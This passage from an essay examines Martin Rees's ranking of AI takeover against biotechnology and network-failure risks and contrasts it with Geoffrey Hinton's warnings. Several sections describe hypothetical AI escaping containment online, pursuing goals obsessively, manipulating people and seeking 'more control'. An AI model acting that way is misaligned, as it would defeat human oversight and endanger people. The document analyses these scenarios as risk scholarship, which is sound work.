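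The founders' differences also look much smaller when likelihood and severity are considered separately. In the Templeton interviews, Price said he thought the risk of a man-made pandemic was quite high, but that most such pandemics, even ones that killed millions, would fall short of an existential risk. Rees could have agreed with all of this. He was mostly talking about severe setbacks in the next couple of decades, and biotechnology ranks first among the risks of those. Tallinn and Price had founded a centre to study the end of humanity, and AI is a much stronger candidate for causing that.

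The second reading fits Rees's ranking of risks better, because he placed AI below biotechnology in every near-term list he gave. The first reading is right on a smaller point, that by 2017 Rees treated AI takeover as a question on which serious scientists disagreed and no longer attributed the idea to cranks. His co-founders may have caused this change, but Bostrom's book and DeepMind's results appeared in the same few years, and he cited both.

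## "On the Future" (2018) and after: AI takeover, network failure and machine successors

Rees's fullest account of AI is in *On the Future* (Rees, 2021), which Princeton University Press first published in 2018 and reissued in 2021 with a preface about Covid-19. AI fills about 25 pages of the chapter on humanity's future on Earth, slightly more than biotechnology. Most of those pages are about machines that do what their makers intended, and how they will affect work, privacy and the law.

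### What the book expects of AI

Rees was impressed by AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that received only the rules of Go and became world-class within a day by playing against itself. He expected this kind of learning to be useful wherever a task involves more data than people can handle, such as running an electricity grid or a city's traffic. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, Rees (2019) added as further uses the search for better drugs and for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature.

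At Bath, Rees had raised the drawback that nobody can explain such a system's decisions, which also makes its faults hard to trace. He argued that if an algorithm sets a prison sentence, recommends surgery or turns down a loan, people will expect reasons they can contest, even if machines make better decisions on average. A better average doesn't help someone who was refused a loan because of a mistake in the records and can't correct it without knowing what it was.

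On jobs, he repeated his case for taxing the new wealth and paying for more carers, but he also saw a danger for poor countries. The East Asian "tigers" grew by undercutting Western wages. If robots bring manufacturing back to rich countries, Africa and the Middle East cannot do the same, and he expected resentment, migration and conflict to follow. He was also uneasy about weapons that choose their own targets. In August 2017 the heads of a hundred companies asked the United Nations to outlaw them, but Rees thought it unclear how well a treaty would work, since states might go on developing them in the name of defence.

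Some of the book's expectations have dated quickly. Rees doubted that driverless cars would ever cope safely on roads shared with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers, but Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities. He was right that most drivers would keep their jobs for a long time.

He also thought machines would struggle to learn about people, because they would have to watch people in real homes and workplaces, where life is too slow to supply millions of examples. In early 2020 he told the physicist Sean Carroll, on the Mindscape podcast, that IBM's quiz-winning computer Watson could not tell whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. He did not foresee that machines could learn a great deal about people and the world from what people had already written. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would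 take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Rees did better on computer coding, which he listed among the white-collar work that machines could take over. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

### The ranking after 2017

Rees's order of near-term risks barely changed during this period. In a talk for the website Edge in May 2017, *Curtains For Us All?* (Rees, 2017), he put a lone environmental fanatic with a pathogen "number one on my list of not entirely unrealistic scares". While promoting the book in 2018, he said that his worry was "particularly about bio and cyber", as quoted in Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018). He included AI in other interviews that year, listing "cyber, AI, and bio" for Powell in *Crunch Time for the Human Race* and "bio, cyber, IT, and AI" in Undark's *On Humanity’s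 Tenuous Future*. But both times he explained that these technologies let a few people do enormous harm, which treats AI as a tool that people could misuse.

On Carroll's Mindscape podcast, Rees said his concern for the next ten years was the misuse of biotechnology and cyber technology, by error or design. He wanted to avoid the word "existential", because only "rather science fiction-like scenarios" involved wiping everybody out. When Carroll pointed out that Rees's own centre had the word in its name, Rees replied that "extreme" or "catastrophic" would describe its work better.

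The 2021 preface lists a massive cyberattack, bioerror or bioterror, a cascading failure of infrastructure and an accidental nuclear war, but not an AI takeover. That April, Rees included "advanced AI" among the dangerous technologies he listed for the American Physical Society, which issued the press release *Unconventional takes on pandemics and nuclear defense could protect humanity* (2021). According to the release, his worry about AI was the loss of privacy, security and freedom, and he called biohackers the particularly underappreciated threat. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a book from the Cambridge centre, he again named engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks, and mentioned AI only when he wondered how society could flourish in an "AI-dominated world".

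According to Kundu in *TL;DR Shorts*, by November 2024 Rees thought the hype about AI was exaggerated and that people should worry about things going wrong rather than about a superintelligence taking over.

Rees was blunter on the broadcaster Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America, where he was "very skeptical" of AI takeover and feared network failure and engineered pathogens more. The interview most likely dates from the second half of August 2025. Keen's introduction calls the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton "yesterday's guest", and Hinton's episode was online by 28 August. In that episode, Hinton proposed giving AI a mother's instincts, an idea that Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, had reported from a conference on 14 August.

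In June 2026 he named the same two fears in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*. The magazine adds that such events could "even threaten human existence", a stronger claim than Rees usually makes.

Two interviews are weak evidence that Rees ranked AI takeover near the top. According to a summary that CSER posted, the host of an undated podcast asked Rees "why he considers AI to be among one of the foremost existential risks". The wording is the host's, and the summary also contains the old misreading of Rees's estimate, that he gave human beings a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century. In an extract also on CSER's website, a Sunday Times interviewer put AI beside cyberattacks and novel viruses as something a person could "fiddle with" at home. Both interviews are reminders, though, that Rees has never left AI off the agenda.

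### Why he doubts a takeover

Rees accepts that a takeover is possible. In *On the Future* he returns to the machine that gets loose on the internet, and adds that it might pursue its goal obsessively because common sense is hard to instil. He asks developers to avoid any scenario in which a machine "takes over", and says the stakes are too high to ignore the risk even if it is highly improbable. But he gives takeover one sentence in the section called "Truly Existential Risks?", where he spends several pages on particle accelerators.

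Much of his scepticism rests on a comparison with dangers that already exist. Modern societies depend on electricity, air traffic control, international finance and supply chains, and a fault or an attack in one place can spread through all of them. He told Keen that society could collapse within "two or three days" of such a failure. On Mindscape he cited a 2012 US Department of Defense report, which said that a cyberattack by a hostile state on the East Coast's electricity would merit a nuclear response. He still worries about pathogens because a small laboratory is enough to make one.

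Covid-19 was a partial test of how fragile societies are. Rees had expected serious unrest once patients overwhelmed the hospitals, which he thought could happen before 1 per cent of people had died. By his own figure, Covid had killed about 0.3 per cent of the population in Britain and the United States when he wrote the preface. Hospitals came under great strain, but neither society broke down, which suggests that he underrates how well people cope. He credits the internet with helping people through the lockdowns, and this supports his fear of network failure, since a pandemic during a long blackout would have been far worse.

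Rees told Carroll that human-level general intelligence was a long way off, and that robots still could not move pieces on a real chessboard as well as a child can. The progress of AI trained on written text has weakened his argument about thinking, but less so his argument about dexterity, because nobody has written down every movement it takes to tie a shoelace.

He also expects progress to level off. Only twelve years separated the first satellite from the first Moon landing, and human spaceflight has advanced little since. Airliners went from the first transatlantic flight to the jumbo jet in fifty years, then hardly changed for another fifty. Progress of this kind follows an S-shaped curve, in which the proportional growth rate depends on how close the technology's level x has come to its ceiling L:

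growth rate = k(1 − x/L)

where k is the rate at the start. When x is a tenth of L, growth has slowed by only 10 per cent, although a tenfold improvement is still to come. So the curve may well describe AI, but its early part can't show whether the ceiling lies below human ability or far above it.

Aviation is also a doubtful comparison. Rees himself says supersonic travel failed because there was no economic pressure for it, but there is such pressure for AI. In his Edge talk he said "this time it is different", and his reason was how much money companies were putting into the field. AI progress has not levelled off in the two years since he told Kundu that progress tends to do so.

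Rees's argument is weakest on the AI's own motives. Carroll asked him about a very intelligent system with no interest in human flourishing. Rees granted that nobody could keep it in a box once everyday devices were online, and that it might act against human interests. But he saw this as no different in principle from the misuse of any other technology, and said, "So I don't worry so much about that." Misuse requires a person, whom the police might find and stop, but if the system itself is making plans, stopping that person may change nothing.

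### Hinton's case against him

Hinton disagrees with Rees on this point. He is one of the founders of modern machine learning, as Rees notes in the book, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. On Keen On America he treated misuse by bad actors as a fundamentally different threat from AI outgrowing its need for humans. He regards AI systems as beings that can understand, plan and potentially manipulate people, and he expects superintelligence within 5 to 20 years. In Rogelberg's report he warns that AI will try to "get more control". A machine, like Price's furniture factory, would not need to be hostile to do so. Hinton thinks people cannot keep a system submissive once it is cleverer than they are, so developers should make it care about people, as a mother cares for a much weaker child.

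Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, but he told Keen that the number means "nobody's got a clue", so it is no better founded than Rees's 50 per cent. Hinton knows far more than Rees about how these systems work. Rees said in his Edge talk that on AI he was "a follower" and "in no sense an expert", and Overcoming Bias' *On the Future by Rees* opens with the book's warning about famous scientists who over-reach in other fields as they age. But building a neural network is a different skill from forecasting what society will do with it, and nobody has a track record in predicting superintelligence.

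If Hinton's dates are even roughly right, Rees can no longer treat AI takeover as a problem for the distant future. Rees told Keen that a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years may be more likely than ever, and Hinton's forecast covers almost the same years.

Rees's values also give a reason to rank a takeover higher on the list. He told Carroll that the death of everybody would be much worse than the death of 90 per cent, because it would destroy all future development. Even counting only people alive today, a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, while a 50 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million means 10 million. On these invented figures, the pandemic would rank higher by likelihood multiplied by severity only if the chance of extinction through AI were below about one in 800. Rees may believe it is that low, but he has not given a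 probability.

### AI plus something else

AI can add to the other risks, although the dispute over which risk comes first treats them as separate. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, told Physics Today that the worry about AI is generally "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command, infrastructure, cyberattacks or disinformation. Hinton's list of near-term dangers includes viruses designed with AI and cyberattacks that could bring down major banks, which are Rees's two worst fears with AI added.

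Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the next ten years carry a 5 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic and a 1 per cent chance of an AI takeover. Suppose also that the chance of a pandemic would be only 2 per cent if nobody could use AI to design the pathogen. A ranking by type of disaster puts the pandemic ahead by 5 to 1. But without AI, 4 of the 6 percentage points of danger would disappear. Measured that way, AI moves from the bottom of the list to the top, even though the estimates are the same.

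Network failure is just as hard to classify. Rees praises AI's skill at running electricity grids but complains that people cannot always trace its faults. If such a fault brought down a grid under AI control, AI would have caused a network failure without taking over. Rees recognises the overlap, having told Carroll that AI helps cyberattackers. Physics Today also reports his view that catastrophes from "error or terror" could do more damage as AI and biotechnology advance.

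### Machines as successors

In the longer term, Rees does expect machines to take over, and he is mostly cheerful about it. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015), he wrote that experts disagree about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel", and he used almost the same words in the book.

Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce humans, and the Sun has six billion left, so Rees sees no reason to think that people are the end of the process. Future change will also be much faster than natural selection, because people can redesign themselves and their machines within centuries.

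Next, he argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of biological brains, that human brains may already be near the limit, and that electronic brains face no such limit. He admits that biological brains still use far less energy. When AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, its hardware used hundreds of kilowatts, while Lee's brain used about thirty watts. High energy use is a serious handicap for a machine with a limited energy supply, but much less of one for a machine that can build solar collectors in space.

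Rees thinks electronic minds will flourish in space. They need no air, may prefer zero gravity and, being nearly immortal, would not be put off by a journey of thousands of years. In his 2015 Christmas essay he already called space the preferred arena for advanced AI, but he also expected machines to dominate the Earth. By his 2017 Edge talk, he thought the posthuman era would probably begin on Mars.

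The Martian part of Rees's scenario depends on human settlers. He suggests that a few thrill-seekers may have set up bases on Mars by 2100. They will be badly adapted to the planet and beyond the reach of regulators on Earth, so they will have both the motive and the freedom to alter their children with genetic and cyborg technology. Within a few centuries their descendants could be a new species, and later perhaps entirely electronic. Human settlement is the shakiest premise, because Rees also says that the practical case for sending people into space weakens with every advance in robots. A tiny colony might also struggle to maintain the laboratories it would need. But Rees could drop the settlers and keep his conclusion, since robots sent from Earth could lead to the same future.

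Rees therefore thinks that most intelligence in the universe may be electronic. If a biological civilisation uses technology for 10,000 years and its machines then last a billion, someone who came across it at a random moment would find the machines about 99,999 times in 100,000. This is why he expects any alien signal to come from a machine. The calculation assumes that civilisations usually survive long enough to build such machines, and Rees worries about whether ours will survive this century.

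### Whether the succession would be good

Rees does not claim to know whether such machines would be conscious. Consciousness might emerge in any sufficiently complex network, or it might be limited to the wet brains of humans, apes and dogs. He told Undark that the question matters. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, by contrast, thought that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. In Rees's view, the posthuman future looks bleak if the machines are "zombies", with great abilities but no inner life, because nobody would be there to appreciate the universe they inherit. If they are conscious, he thinks we should welcome their "hegemony".

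It would be hard to find out whether a machine was conscious. In the Edge talk Rees said that he can tell only by analogy that another person is not a zombie, and that the same will be true of AI. The analogy is much weaker for a machine, which has no brain like ours and may have learned to talk about feelings from what people wrote about theirs. Consciousness would also not be enough to make the succession good, because a conscious machine could be cruel or miserable. In the 2019 lecture Rees said he had "zero confidence" that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now would have any emotional resonance with us.

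The science journalist Anjana Ahuja thought Rees was much too calm about super-intelligent machines usurping our species. In *Reasons to be cheerless*, her review of the book for the New Statesman, Ahuja (2018) called him "strangely enervated" about the prospect and concluded that he has no special affection for humanity and sees it as a mere staging post in evolution. That conclusion goes too far, since Rees writes in the book that an end to the human story would sadden those now living.

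But he invites the complaint by conflating two very different events. One is a slow succession, in which descendants whom people chose to create spread through space over thousands or millions of years while others stay on Earth. The other is a sudden displacement this century, in which people now alive lose control to machines they did not choose as heirs. In the passage Ahuja objects to, Rees says it may take centuries or "just decades" for machines to transcend flesh-and-blood humans, and calls the prospect a cause for optimism either way. His argument about cosmic time supports optimism only about the slow version. He does distinguish the two elsewhere in the book, saying that he would not wish for such rapid change on Earth and that "our survival will depend on ensuring that the AI on Earth remains 'benevolent'". Hinton would agree, but Rees puts this in a chapter about space and does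 not explain how anyone could ensure it.
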